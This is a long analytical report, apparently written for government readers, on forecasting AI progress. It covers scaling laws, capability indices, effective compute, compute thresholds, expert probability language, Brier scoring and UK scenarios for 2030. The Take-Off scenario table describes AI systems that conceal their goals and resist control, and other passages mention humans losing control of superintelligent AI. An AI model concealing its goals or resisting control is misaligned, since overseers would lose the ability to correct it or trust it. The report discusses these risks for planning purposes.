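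The published coefficients are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. For Chinchilla they give:

L = 1.69 + 406.4/(7 × 10^10)^0.34 + 410.7/(1.4 × 10^12)^0.28 = 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163 ≈ 1.94

A loss of 1.94 means the model typically gives the right token a probability of about one in seven. Training compute is roughly 6 × parameters × training tokens, which comes to 5.9 × 10^23 FLOP for Chinchilla.

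Two years later, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the original data points from the colours of the dots in a published chart and refitted the equation to them. They got E = 1.817, A = 482, B = 2,085, α = 0.348 and β = 0.366. Hoffmann and colleagues had rounded β too far, and their fitting program had stopped before it found the best values, as one of their paper's lead authors confirmed. Margins of error as narrow as theirs would have required about 600,000 training runs.

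The new coefficients put Chinchilla's loss at 1.97, close to the original equation's 1.94, but change how much of that loss comes from limited text and how much from limited model size. In the original equation, limited text adds twice as much to the loss as limited size, which implies that Chinchilla's developers should have used about 70 tokens per parameter instead of 20. In the new version the two contributions are nearly equal, and about 20 is right. The correction therefore supports Hoffmann and colleagues' advice, even though it contradicts their published equation. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) shows that the advice is also simpler to apply under the new fit, because the best ratio of tokens to parameters stays almost constant at any budget when α and β are about equal.

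The correction matters more for forecasting. The two equations' predictions differ by less than 2% for Chinchilla itself. For a model with ten times Chinchilla's parameters and ten times its training text, and so a hundred times its compute, the original equation predicts a loss of 1.81 and the new one predicts 1.89. Under the new equation, no amount of compute could bring the loss down to 1.81, because the equation has a floor of 1.817.

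*Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) found a similar weakness in the form of the equation itself. The equation describes the original data well when fitted to all of the data. But when researchers fitted it to small training runs and used it to predict larger ones, as forecasters always have to do, the predictions got worse as the gap in compute widened.

### From loss to dangerous abilities

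Even a perfect forecast of the loss would be of little use to an official responsible for cyber defence, because the loss is an average over all kinds of text, very little of which concerns breaking into computers. The loss also depends on how a developer splits text into tokens, so officials can't directly compare one company's figure with another's.

A model can also gain an ability suddenly while its loss falls smoothly. Suppose an attack takes 50 steps and fails if the model gets any of them wrong. A model that gets each step right 80% of the time completes about one attack in 70,000. At 95% per step it completes 8% of attacks, and at 99%, 61%. An evaluator who records only completed attacks would see no progress for a long time and then rapid progress. Researchers call such abilities emergent, and disagree about whether they really appear suddenly or only seem to because of how evaluators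 score them.

Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, tried to predict these abilities without training any models. They collected the scores of 77 public models on standard tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and programming. Then they looked for the few underlying abilities that could account for the pattern of scores. One general ability explained nearly 80% of the variation, and three abilities together explained about 97%. Within each family of models, built to the same recipe at different sizes, general ability rose in a straight line with the logarithm of compute:

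S = θ × log C + ν

S is the ability, C is the training compute, and θ and ν describe how efficiently that model family turns compute into ability. Ruan and colleagues then fitted an S-shaped curve that converts the underlying abilities into success on a harder task. Using data only from models weaker than GPT-3.5, they accurately predicted how GPT-4 would do on tasks that require a model to act as an agent. Programming skill contributed most to the prediction.

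This method suits a government team well because it needs test results from only 10 to 20 models and works for closed models whose compute is secret. But GPT-4 was already a year old, so Ruan and colleagues were predicting data they had set aside, which is easier than predicting the performance of a model nobody has built, though they also registered their formulas in advance so that others could check them against later models. The method also requires that some weaker models already have a little success at the harder task. Ministers would most like a forecast when every model so far has failed at a task such as designing a working cyberweapon, but then there is no curve to fit.

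### Combining many tests into one index

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, addressed a different problem. Most standard tests, or benchmarks, become too easy within a few years, so no single one covers a long period. Their model places AI systems and benchmarks on the same scale:

score = σ(a × (C − D))

Here C is the system's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, a is how sharply scores rise with capability, and σ is the logistic function, a curve that METR also fits to its results. A system whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. If a is 4, a system half a unit more capable scores 88% and one half a unit less capable scores 12%. Old and new systems rarely take the same tests, but they can be compared through a chain of systems in which each shares tests with the next. The researchers estimated all the values together from 1,324 scores,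 for 179 models on 38 benchmarks.

Epoch AI publishes the Epoch Capabilities Index, a continuously updated version that uses a different numerical scale and now combines 41 benchmarks. Google DeepMind paid for the original research and some of its staff co-wrote it, so a company whose models the index ranks helped design the method. However, Epoch owns the index and has made the code public.

On the paper's original scale, the best models improved by about 0.55 units a year, roughly the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. Ho and colleagues found that a simple extrapolation from September 2024 would have been slightly too low over the following year, because developers then began to release reasoning models. They also found that the rate of improvement nearly doubled from about April 2024.

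A government could use this method to watch for further accelerations, but it would get many false alarms. In simulations where progress was steady, the method detected an acceleration 38% of the time on average. If one period in ten contains a real acceleration and the method detects every one, fewer than a quarter of its alarms will be correct. Ho and colleagues recommend treating an alarm as a reason to investigate.

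The index is also hard to translate into practical abilities. In Epoch AI's *Interpreting ECI*, a version of GPT-5 mini with an index value of 142 scores 78% on a mock mathematics competition and 19% on FrontierMath, a much harder set of problems. Models with similar index values can also have different strengths. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* puts OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 166 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 at 164, but on software engineering alone Fable leads by 167 to 164. Finding flaws in software has more in common with engineering than with mathematics, so an official who used the overall ranking to judge cyber risk might focus on the wrong model.

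The Epoch Capabilities Index's single scale fits people even less well than it fits AI models. Most people find abstract puzzles easy but do little better than chance on graduate-level science questions, while many models show the opposite pattern. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* therefore replaces the single score with scores for four skills, each with a margin of error. This seems better for security work, provided that one of the skills is closely related to the threat being assessed. The original index's benchmarks lean towards mathematics and reasoning, so even a large rise in it is weak evidence that models can help with biological weapons.

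### Effective compute

Scaling laws hold the training method fixed, but methods improve, so developers can reach a given level of capability with less compute than before. Forecasters combine growth in compute and better methods into one measure, effective compute, which is the compute used in training multiplied by the efficiency gain from better algorithms and data.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that the compute used to train the most compute-intensive models has grown about fivefold a year. If that continues for two years, actual compute will grow 25-fold. Effective compute, which also counts efficiency gains, will grow (5 × 3)² = 225-fold if efficiency triples each year, or (5 × 6)² = 900-fold if it improves sixfold each year. The extra factor of 9 or 36 comes from the assumed efficiency gains.

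Estimates of the rate of algorithmic progress are very uncertain. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) estimates that better algorithms alone double effective compute every 8.4 months, or multiply it by 2.7 a year, with a 95% interval of about 1.8 to 6.3. *The Price of Progress* (2025) gives a similar figure, about three times a year, based on the falling price of running open models after allowing for cheaper hardware. Ho and colleagues estimated six times a year from their capability scale, with a range from 1 (no improvement) to 50.

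Other researchers' estimates fall well outside the range of three to six times a year. Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* estimates 1.6 times a year when the data and model size stay fixed. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from MIRI, a non-profit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, tracks the model that reached each level of capability with the least training compute. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, published in February 2026, Anson Ho reviews estimates from 1.1 to 300 times a year. His own best guess is 10, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50, though he says he might answer differently on another day.

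| Source of the estimate | What it measures | Efficiency gain per year | Effective compute after two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gundlach | Algorithms, with data and model size fixed | 1.6 times | 64 times |
| *The Price of Progress* | Cost of running open models | 3 times | 225 times |
| Ho and colleagues | Training compute for a given capability score | 6 times | 900 times |
| Epoch AI | Best guess for all training, including the later stages | 10 times | 2,500 times |
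| MIRI | Cheapest model to reach a given capability | 60 times | 90,000 times |

The estimates differ partly because they measure different things. Catching up is easier than leading, since a follower can copy methods and train on a stronger model's output, so MIRI's figure is better evidence of how soon others can match a frontier model than of progress at the frontier itself. Even researchers measuring the same thing have little data, because developers seldom publish their training compute and few tests last long enough to compare models from different years. Ho's earlier method assumed that all developers had equally good algorithms at any given time, and he accepts that this may have made its estimated growth rate up to nine times too high.

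Multiplying growth in compute by growth in algorithmic efficiency is also a problem, because the two may not be independent. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) estimates that efficiency grew about 3,360 times over roughly a decade for models trained at large scale, but perhaps only 20 times for very small ones. Most of the gain came from the move to the transformer, the design behind today's language models, which benefits more from extra compute than its predecessor did. If this is right, part of the progress that analysts attribute to better algorithms depends on using more compute, and it would shrink if compute stopped growing. However, the evidence is limited, because the experiments were tiny by current standards and the researchers had to extrapolate across a factor of about 100,000 in compute.

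Despite its range of 64 to 90,000, the projection is still of some use for forecasting capability, because capability rises with the logarithm of compute. Ho and colleagues model capability as C = k × ln F + b, where F is training compute, k is the return on extra compute, and b rises as methods improve. They estimated k from three generations of Meta's Llama models. The table combines each result with two assumptions about future compute.

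| Models used to estimate k | k | Efficiency gain per year | Yearly rise in capability if compute grows five times a year | Yearly rise if compute stays flat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 0.18 | 5 times | 0.59 | 0.30 |
| Llama 2 | 0.20 | 4 times | 0.58 | 0.26 |
| Llama 3.1 | 0.12 | 20 times | 0.59 | 0.40 |

If compute keeps growing, a fourfold annual efficiency gain and a twentyfold one lead to almost the same forecast, because Ho and colleagues fitted all three versions to the same past progress. A version that attributes less of that progress to compute has to attribute more to better methods. The versions differ when compute stops growing, with progress continuing at 45% to 68% of its former pace. Uncertainty about efficiency therefore has little effect on a forecast that present trends will continue. It matters much more for a forecast of what a chip shortage or an export ban would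 achieve, which a government is more likely to ask for.

### Why training compute has become a weaker guide

Until 2024, developers used almost all of a model's training compute for pre-training, in which the model learns to predict text. The Chinchilla equation covers only this stage. Developers have since put much more compute into reinforcement learning, a later stage in which the model attempts problems and training strengthens whatever led to success. Reinforcement learning can make a model better at programming without making it better at predicting the next word.

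Before GPT-5, each full generation of OpenAI's GPT models used about 100 times the compute of the one before. If GPT-5 had followed that pattern, it would have needed about 10^27 FLOP for pre-training, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*. A forecast that extended the pattern would have been far too high. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) concludes that GPT-5 probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5, a weaker model released earlier the same year. Reasoning methods that appeared in 2024 let developers cut pre-training by roughly a factor of ten for the same performance. In Epoch's illustration, $20 million of pre-training and $2 million of later training achieve what previously took $200 million of pre-training and the same amount of later training.

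GPT-5 was an extreme case of a broader pattern. Epoch found that most leading models released in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times its training compute. Fivefold annual growth would have multiplied compute by about 56 over that period. The fivefold trend describes the models that use the most compute, which aren't always the best ones. An analyst who applied it to the best models would have overestimated their compute by a factor of at least 18, at a time when their capabilities were growing faster than before.

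The final training run doesn't account for all the compute a developer uses. Epoch thinks GPT-5 probably took more compute to develop than GPT-4.5 once experiments are included. Developers also use large models to write training text for smaller ones, and it isn't clear whether the large model's compute should count towards the small one's total. In an early example of using a large model to train a smaller one, DistilBERT kept 97% of the larger model's performance with 3% of the training compute.

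Developers also have a commercial reason to depart from the best ratio of text to parameters. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that 20 tokens per parameter gives the lowest loss for a fixed training budget, but a smaller model trained for longer costs less to run. By Besiroglu and colleagues' coefficients, a model with a tenth of Chinchilla's parameters, trained on ten times as much text, would use the same training compute and have a loss of 2.03 instead of 1.97, but would cost about a tenth as much to run. The developer, or an attacker, can then spend the savings on longer reasoning or more attempts at each task, and AISI's experiments with token budgets show how much that can raise a model's success. Analysts can't estimate this spending from training compute.

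Epoch expected the shift to be temporary. Once later training makes up a large share of total compute, developers can't expand it much further without expanding the whole budget. Epoch therefore predicted in September 2025 that GPT-6 would probably use more compute than GPT-4.5. Outsiders can't check this prediction because there are no public compute estimates for the closed models of 2026. Government forecasters now have to get those figures from the developers or work without them.

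### What governments still use compute for

Compute still has a large advantage over tests: developers know roughly how much they will use before training begins, so a law can impose duties on a model before anyone can evaluate it. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP, about 17 times the compute used to train Chinchilla. California's frontier AI law sets its threshold at 10^26 FLOP and includes later training, such as reinforcement learning, in the total.

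A fixed threshold gets less accurate each year. If efficiency triples annually, then after two years a developer can match a model at the European threshold with 1.1 × 10^24 FLOP. If it improves sixfold each year, 2.8 × 10^23 is enough, which is less than Chinchilla used. As chips get cheaper, ordinary models that raise no concern also cross the threshold. Thresholds are still useful for deciding which developers must report to a regulator and which models need testing first, but they are a poor way to decide which models are safe. Even if a legislature uses them only as a filter, it should expect to revise them often.

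Export controls rest on a similar assumption, that a country with fewer chips will build weaker AI. The United States has restricted sales of the most advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, though it has changed the terms several times. The figures from Ho and colleagues suggest that a country whose compute stopped growing would still progress, but more slowly, if it could keep up with advances in method, which might be difficult. According to Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and Gradient Updates of 2025*, most of OpenAI's compute in 2024 went on experiments, which the size of its final training runs would barely reflect. A shortage of chips would therefore also slow the search for better methods, and it would limit how many copies of a finished model a state could run.

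Analysts estimate how large a training run a rival state could carry out by multiplying the number of its chips by their speed, the share of that speed they achieve in practice, and the length of the run. For example, a state with 100,000 chips that each perform 10^15 floating-point operations (FLOP) a second could train a model with about 3 × 10^26 FLOP by running them at 40% efficiency for 90 days. The number of chips is hard to establish because states may smuggle them or rent data centres abroad. The result is also only an upper limit, because the state may prefer to use its chips for something else.

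Estimates of how long a chip shortage delays a developer again depend on the uncertain rate of algorithmic progress. If the frontier's compute grows five times a year, a rival with a fifth of the compute would be a year behind, measured by compute alone. But if the rival's methods are equally good and algorithmic efficiency improves three to six times a year for everyone, the rival reaches the same effective compute only six or seven months later.

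## Expert judgement, probabilities and scenarios

Forecasters rely on expert judgement when they lack the past measurements needed for trend lines and the training runs needed for scaling laws. They lack both for some of the questions ministers ask, because nobody has a long record of AI making original discoveries or of superintelligent systems escaping human control. Forecasters then interview experts, ask them for probabilities, or work with them to write scenarios.

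### Interviews about what AI can't yet do

*Understanding AI Trajectories* (Heitmann, Hinrichsen and colleagues, 2025), by AISI's Strategic Awareness team, examines the obstacles between today's AI and artificial general intelligence (AGI), which the team defines as systems that could automate most cognitive labour. The team reviewed the literature, interviewed experts inside and outside AISI, and held a workshop with the institute's researchers. For each obstacle, they identified evidence that would show it weakening. This is more useful to a government team than a list of dates because it gives the team specific developments to watch for. If an expert doubts that AGI is near because models can't learn on the job, for example, AISI can watch for models that can.

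AISI mostly interviewed people who believe that scaling up language models will be enough to produce AGI, because it wanted to examine a relatively early arrival. It warned that the results don't represent the full range of expert opinion. This is a sensible way to find the obstacles on a fast route to AGI, but it can't show how likely that route is. Other British security researchers doubt that scale is enough. *UK urged to broaden AI strategy beyond scaling race* (Horton, 2026) reports that the Alan Turing Institute's Centre for Emerging Technology and Security expects future breakthroughs to come from a mix of techniques, hybrid systems and specialised models.

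The study lists eight limitations, which AISI's *Mapping the limitations of current AI systems* (2025) summarises under six headings.

| Obstacle | Evidence of progress that AISI suggested |
|---|---|
| Work that is hard to check, such as strategic decisions | Wins in competitions with human judges, such as essay prizes |
| Tasks that take people a long time | Longer time horizons, including outside software |
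| Messy surroundings, with other people and unexpected problems | Success in field trials, such as running a vending machine at a profit |
| Unreliability | Fewer false statements and fewer errors in long chains of reasoning |
| Poor adaptability | Models that update themselves from experience outside the laboratory |
| Lack of original insight | AI hypotheses that survive testing, and AI papers in top journals |

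Difficulty with long tasks is the obstacle that has weakened most. METR had found that the length of tasks models can complete with 50% success, called their time horizon, doubles every seven months. In October 2025, AISI extrapolated that trend and projected that models would reach month-long tasks by 2030. GPT-5's horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes in August 2025, so the trend implied about four hours by February 2026. Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours, although some of the gap is due to METR changing its tasks in between. A working month of 167 hours is 3.8 doublings beyond 12 hours. Models would reach it in spring 2028 if the horizon doubles every seven months, or in mid-2027 if it doubles every 4.2 months, as AISI later estimated from METR's data.

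Models have made some progress in messy environments. When AISI wrote its summary, an Anthropic model had recently run a vending machine and failed to make a profit. By the following spring, AISI had seen two models complete one of its multi-step cyberattack simulations, though a simulation is still more orderly than a real shop. Reliability and performance on hard-to-check work have changed less, as OpenAI's workplace figures and METR's November update showed. The study therefore identified well where progress would be slow, but its extrapolation for long tasks now looks too cautious.

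When researchers interview experts, the interviewer decides which remarks matter, and readers can't see how many experts would endorse them. The Delphi method reduces this problem by asking a group of experts to rate the ideas. For a 2024 government study of AI skills, the polling company Ipsos held 22 hour-long interviews and then had experts assess and rank the ideas, which showed where they agreed. AISI could do the same with its eight limitations.

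### Giving words a number

Experts often express likelihoods in words. *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis* (Ho, Budescu and colleagues, 2015) describes several ways to express a probability, including a precise value, a range and a phrase. Phrases are easy to use, but people attach different numbers to them, and readers of intelligence assessments have sometimes understood lower probabilities than the analysts meant.

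British intelligence analysts tie each phrase that expresses likelihood to a range of probabilities. They use the probability yardstick in *Explaining uncertainty in UK intelligence assessment*, from the Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment (PHIA). According to the Joint Intelligence Organisation, PHIA's team maintains standards for more than 1,700 analysts across government.

| Term | Probability |
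|---|---|
| Remote chance | Above 0% to about 5% |
| Highly unlikely | About 10% to 20% |
| Unlikely | About 25% to 35% |
| Realistic possibility | About 40% to just under 50% |
| Likely or probable | About 55% to 75% |
| Highly likely | About 80% to 90% |
| Almost certain | About 95% to just under 100% |

PHIA drew on academic research to match the terms as closely as possible to what an average reader takes them to mean. The scale also stops analysts from using words such as "might" to imply a judgement without making one. An estimate of 52% falls in a gap between two ranges, so the analyst has to decide whether the event is more likely than not. Defence Intelligence, which publishes assessments of Russia's war in Ukraine, has explained the scale to the public.

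The yardstick covers only likelihood, so analysts have to express their confidence separately. An analyst can be very confident that a fair coin has a 50% chance of landing heads but have almost no confidence in her own 50% estimate for AGI by 2040. AISI's directors were describing their confidence when they called themselves "highly uncertain" in the November letter that IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'* (2026) reported.

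Probability words can also mislead when the stakes are extreme. Alex Turner, a former Google DeepMind scientist, put the chance that advanced AI causes human extinction or a catastrophic derailment of civilisation at roughly one in three, according to NDTV Profit's *Sounding the Alarm* (2026). He said the figure was intuitive and didn't come from a formal model. On the yardstick, one in three is "unlikely", which might lead a busy minister to overlook the risk. For dangers on this scale, officials should give the number as well as the word.

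### A "realistic possibility" of catastrophe

In September 2026 the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, twice used the yardstick's phrase "realistic possibility". NDTV's *Humans Could Lose Control Of 'Superintelligent AI' Within 5 Years* quotes its report as finding "a realistic possibility" that superintelligent systems will emerge in the next five years. According to Qazinform's *Turing Institute urges action on frontier AI risks*, the researchers also found broad agreement on "the realistic possibility of catastrophic AI risk", but gave the timing only as the "short to medium term".

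If the institute used "realistic possibility" as the yardstick defines it, it gave superintelligence a 40% to 50% chance of arriving by September 2031. In everyday English, the phrase could easily mean 10%. Neither press account mentions the yardstick or any other scale. The statement about superintelligence specifies an event and a deadline, so a probability scale could apply to it, but not to the statement about catastrophe. "Short to medium term" is not a date, and a risk is already a possibility, so it is unclear what would have to happen for that judgement to be right.

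PHIA requires intelligence analysts who express probabilities in words outside its yardstick to explain what those words mean. An independent institute doesn't have to follow PHIA's standards, but many of the officials who read its report will know the yardstick and may read 40% into a phrase that the institute meant in its ordinary sense. Unless the institute states that it is using the yardstick, officials should take the phrase as ordinary English and ask for a number.

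NDTV's article also shows how a probability given for one event can be reported for another. Its opening sentence applies "realistic possibility" to humans losing control of superintelligent machines within five years, but the passage it quotes applies the phrase only to such machines emerging. People can't lose control of a machine that doesn't exist, so loss of control can't be more probable than emergence. If superintelligence had a 45% chance of emerging and people then had a one-in-three chance of losing control of it, the chance of both would be 15%, which is "highly unlikely" on the yardstick.

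### Scoring a forecaster

Forecasts with numbers let officials check whether a forecaster is any good. The usual measure is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecasts and what happened:

B = [(p₁ − o₁)² + (p₂ − o₂)² + … + (pₙ − oₙ)²] / n

Here p is the probability the forecaster gave, o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, and n is the number of questions. A perfect forecaster scores 0, someone who is always certain and always wrong scores 1, and someone who answers 50% to everything scores 0.25. Suppose two forecasters, Ann and Ben, answer three invented questions about the next six months.

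| Question | Outcome | Ann | Ann's squared error | Ben | Ben's squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Will the best model's cyber time horizon double? | Yes | 90% | 0.01 | 60% | 0.16 |
| Will a freely downloadable model match it? | No | 80% | 0.64 | 60% | 0.36 |
| Will another country require licences for AI training? | No | 30% | 0.09 | 40% | 0.16 |
| Brier score | | | 0.247 | | 0.227 |

Ann was closer on two of the three questions, but Ben scores slightly better because squaring the errors gives extra weight to her confident mistake about the downloadable model. If that model had appeared in time, Ann would have scored 0.047 and Ben 0.160. A single outcome can reverse the ranking, so officials need dozens of questions before they can tell skill from luck.

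They also need precise forecasts. If an analyst calls an event "likely" on the yardstick and it happens, her squared error is anywhere from 0.06 to 0.20, depending on which probability in that range she had in mind. If she writes only that it "could" happen, her forecast can't be scored.

The Brier score is of little help in judging forecasts of rare disasters. Suppose one forecaster puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 1% a year and another at 10%. After ten years without one, the first has the better score. But even if 10% was correct, there was about a 35% chance of ten years without a catastrophe, so the difference in scores would be a poor reason to dismiss the second forecaster.

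### Panels and their record

The Forecasting Research Institute runs the most ambitious forecasting panel on AI, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which began in June 2025 and is due to last three years. The institute recruited 339 experts from computer science, the AI industry, economics and AI policy, and surveys them about once a month (Forecasting Research Institute, 2025). They spent a median of 44 minutes on each of the first three surveys and wrote more than 460,000 words of explanation, according to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025). RAND also runs a forecasting platform, but it covers world events in general.

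Members of the public also answer the questions, as do superforecasters, who have unusually accurate records of predicting world events. Some superforecasters qualified through Good Judgment Open, a public forecasting website, and research has found that superforecasters stay accurate over several years. That record comes mostly from geopolitics, where the recent past is often a good guide, and it may be weaker evidence of accuracy in a field where capabilities can double in four months.

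In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the median year is 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters. The experts' answers therefore imply roughly a 40% chance (half of 80%) of AGI by 2050. The panel defines AGI as outperforming a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, a standard similar to the Turing Institute's description of superintelligence. If the Turing Institute's "realistic possibility" does mean 40% or more by 2031, its forecast reaches 40% almost two decades earlier than the experts' forecast.

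Some evidence suggests that the panel is too cautious. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* concluded from recent test results that the median expert was substantially underestimating progress. Researchers who extrapolate trends have also underestimated progress, for example in models that answer without written reasoning. But a panel could underestimate test scores without predicting AGI too late, because tests overstate what models can do at work, and AISI's interviews suggest that tests measure the remaining obstacles badly.

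Long-range forecasts also take years to check. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 80 experts and 89 superforecasters for a tournament on existential risk. It had its first accuracy results in September 2025. By then ministers had hosted a summit, set up AISI and renamed it.

In October 2023, the British government published a paper forecasting the risks of generative AI to 2025. Data Protection Report's *Informative preparatory papers on state of frontier AI and potential safety risks* (2023) summarises it. Officials expected AI to amplify existing risks more than it created new ones, with the greatest impact in areas such as fraud and cyberattacks. They also expected AI to let less skilled attackers carry out attacks that they previously couldn't. The direction of the forecast looks right, given how much the best models improved on AISI's apprentice-level cyber tasks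 by late 2025. But two of the paper's other predictions are hard to assess. It said that there would "almost certainly" be unanticipated threats, which is too broad to test the forecast's accuracy, and that the speed and scale of some threats would increase "sharply", which can't be scored without a measure.

Even a well-designed survey can produce a misleading probability. LEAP described slow, moderate and rapid progress to 2030 and asked what share of panellists would eventually choose each as the best match for what had happened. The Forecasting Research Institute at first presented the answers in a way that confused these shares with probabilities. A panellist who is sure that progress will be moderate, but expects a fifth of her colleagues to call it rapid, would answer 20% for rapid progress even though she thinks it has no chance of happening. Comments under the institute's *Introducing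 LEAP* show that it corrected its report after critics pointed out the error.

The forum post *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's …* (2025) raised a different objection, that even the slow scenario describes AGI or something close to it by the end of 2030. Panellists who expected much less had no suitable option. The correction dealt with how the institute interpreted the answers, but it couldn't recover opinions that the survey's options left out.

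AI models may eventually take over some of this work. On the Forecasting Research Institute's forecasting test, GPT-4 had a difficulty-adjusted Brier score of 0.131, and GPT-4.5, released almost two years later, improved on this with 0.101. A forecaster who was 32 percentage points out on every question would score about 0.10. The institute's *How well can large language models predict the future* cites two guesses at when AI will match the best human forecasters: 10 to 15 years from the statistician Nate Silver, and one to two years from the economist Tyler Cowen.

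A reader objected that the test compares one model's forecast with the median of many superforecasters. This does give the humans an advantage, because individual errors partly cancel out in a group. If two people give 50% and 90% to an event that happens, their squared errors average 0.13, while their average forecast of 70% has a squared error of 0.09. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) argues that the institute's summary made superforecasters sound more bullish about AI than its full report did. Good Judgment manages the pool of superforecasters, so it has an interest in the answer, but its advice to combine human and AI forecasts is reasonable for a government team that can afford both.

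### Scenarios for 2030

The Government Office for Science began its work on frontier AI in 2023 with a paper for the Bletchley summit, and published a full report on its scenarios in April 2025. The office started with five uncertainties: capability, access, safety, adoption and geopolitics. It defined two plausible extremes for each in 2030, which gave 32 combinations. Its researchers checked each outcome against every other and removed the combinations that made no sense, leaving 13. Experts then voted for the five they thought most diverse and informative. More than 70 experts took part in the project.

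*AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), which the Government Office for Science produced with AISI and DSIT, updates the set. It treats job losses as a sixth uncertainty and scores each of the six from 1 to 5.

| Scenario | AI progress | Jobs | Security |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | Slows | Losses mostly in junior and routine roles | Defences contain most harm |
| Open Frontier | Slows | Considerable losses | Misuse is widespread |
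| Augmented Growth | Continues | Some losses, many new roles | Shared standards prevent most severe harm |
| Transformation Economy | Continues | Large losses in office work | Systems are generally safe |
| Take-Off | Accelerates sharply | Widespread losses | Systems conceal goals and resist control |

Slow Burn and Open Frontier are the most useful scenarios to compare. Both score 1 for capability, but security scores 4 in Slow Burn and 2 in Open Frontier, where many more people have access to models close to the frontier. A team that tracked only the best model's time horizon couldn't distinguish the two scenarios, although they would require very different spending on cyber defence.

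Several of the obstacles identified in AISI's interviews also remain in the two slow scenarios, where AI still struggles with open-ended tasks and original ideas, doesn't retain what it learns on the job, and sometimes needs a person to step in. In Take-Off, AI has overcome them. Tracking whether these obstacles persist is therefore a way to judge which kind of future is approaching.

None of the British scenarios has AI staying near its current level. A capability score of 1 still means AI substantially better than today's, and in Slow Burn progress slows only after 2028, by which time AI writes nearly all code. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, as quoted in Computer Weekly's *Second ever international AI safety report published* (2026), considers a wider range, in which progress to 2030 "could plateau near current capability levels", slow, hold steady or accelerate dramatically.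 Shortages of energy, good data or chips might cause a slowdown. A plateau may well be improbable, but scenarios are supposed to cover improbable futures too, and a department that tests a plan against the British scenarios alone won't discover that the plan wastes money if AI stops improving. LEAP's critics found the same gap in its survey.

The office supports its expectation of rapid change with METR's data. In these data, the best models' time horizon rose from about 4 minutes in March 2024 to 12 hours in February 2026. These two points imply a doubling every three months, faster than the four to five months researchers get by fitting a line to all the models. The office acknowledges the limits of METR's tasks and says the scenarios also draw on other evidence and expert judgement.

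### Do scenarios need probabilities?

The Government Office for Science deliberately does not say how likely its scenarios are. It argues that ministers face deep uncertainty, in which even the range of possible outcomes is unknown, and that neither more data nor a probability calculation would resolve it. The scenarios are meant to expose blind spots and test plans, which a department can do even with a scenario it considers improbable.

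The design of the scenarios provides two further reasons not to assign them probabilities. The real future may combine several scenarios or move from one to another, so their probabilities needn't add up to 100%. The scenarios also assume that the British government does nothing new, so a probability would apply to a world that ministers are trying to prevent.

One argument for adding probabilities to scenarios is that ministers will use probabilities even if the office leaves them out, and those will be harder to challenge. Someone who sees two scenarios with slowing progress, two with steady progress and one with take-off may assume probabilities of 40%, 40% and 20%, which nobody at the office has endorsed. Another reader may remember only Take-Off because it is the most frightening.

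The office also has views on how likely the scenarios are, but it leaves readers to infer them when it could have stated them briefly. It expects the frontier AI market to remain highly concentrated until 2030. In the Open Frontier scenario, many companies and countries compete at the frontier, so the office apparently considers it less likely than some of the others.

British officials do estimate probabilities for other dangers. According to a document published by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024), the National Security Risk Assessment includes only risks with a credible possibility of occurring within two years, which generally means at least a 1 in 100,000 chance in the next year. In November 2026, the National Cyber Security Centre told Britain to prepare for an AI-powered attack on critical infrastructure within two years. Cyprus Mail's *Burnham to highlight ‘huge risks’ of frontier AI*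 (2026) reports this warning without a probability. Unlike floods and epidemics, superintelligence has no historical record that the office could use to estimate its probability. But Defence Intelligence used the yardstick to assess the war in Ukraine, even though it also had no long run of similar cases.

Whether a minister needs a probability depends on the decision. She doesn't need one for a policy that helps in all five scenarios, such as repairing old government software. Suppose instead that a measure costs £50 million and would prevent £1 billion of damage in Take-Off and nothing in the other scenarios. Its expected benefit exceeds its cost if the chance of Take-Off is above 5%. Officials then need to judge only whether Take-Off is more than a "remote chance", and can leave open whether the figure is 15% or 40%.

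The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) combines probability estimates with scenarios. Its panellists judged many of the risks under specific scenarios for AI progress, which helped to separate the danger of rapid progress from other dangers. They thought a major AI-driven harm event by 2050 was more likely than not. As an invented example, suppose the chance of a disaster is 10% under slow progress and 40% under rapid progress. The overall risk is then 16% if rapid progress has a 20% chance, and 25% if it has a 50% chance.

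The Government Office for Science could ask a panel for such estimates without rewriting its scenarios. Because the scenarios overlap, the panel should forecast events that would distinguish them, such as whether a freely downloadable model matches the best closed one by the end of 2028. Its forecasts could then be scored well before 2030.

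## Indicators and early warning

A forecast about 2030 is hard to use in 2027 unless officials can tell whether it is coming true. Forecasting teams therefore look for indicators, which are observable signs, chosen in advance, that one possible future is more likely than another. They took the method from military intelligence, where analysts used it to watch for surprise attacks.

### Steps on the way to war

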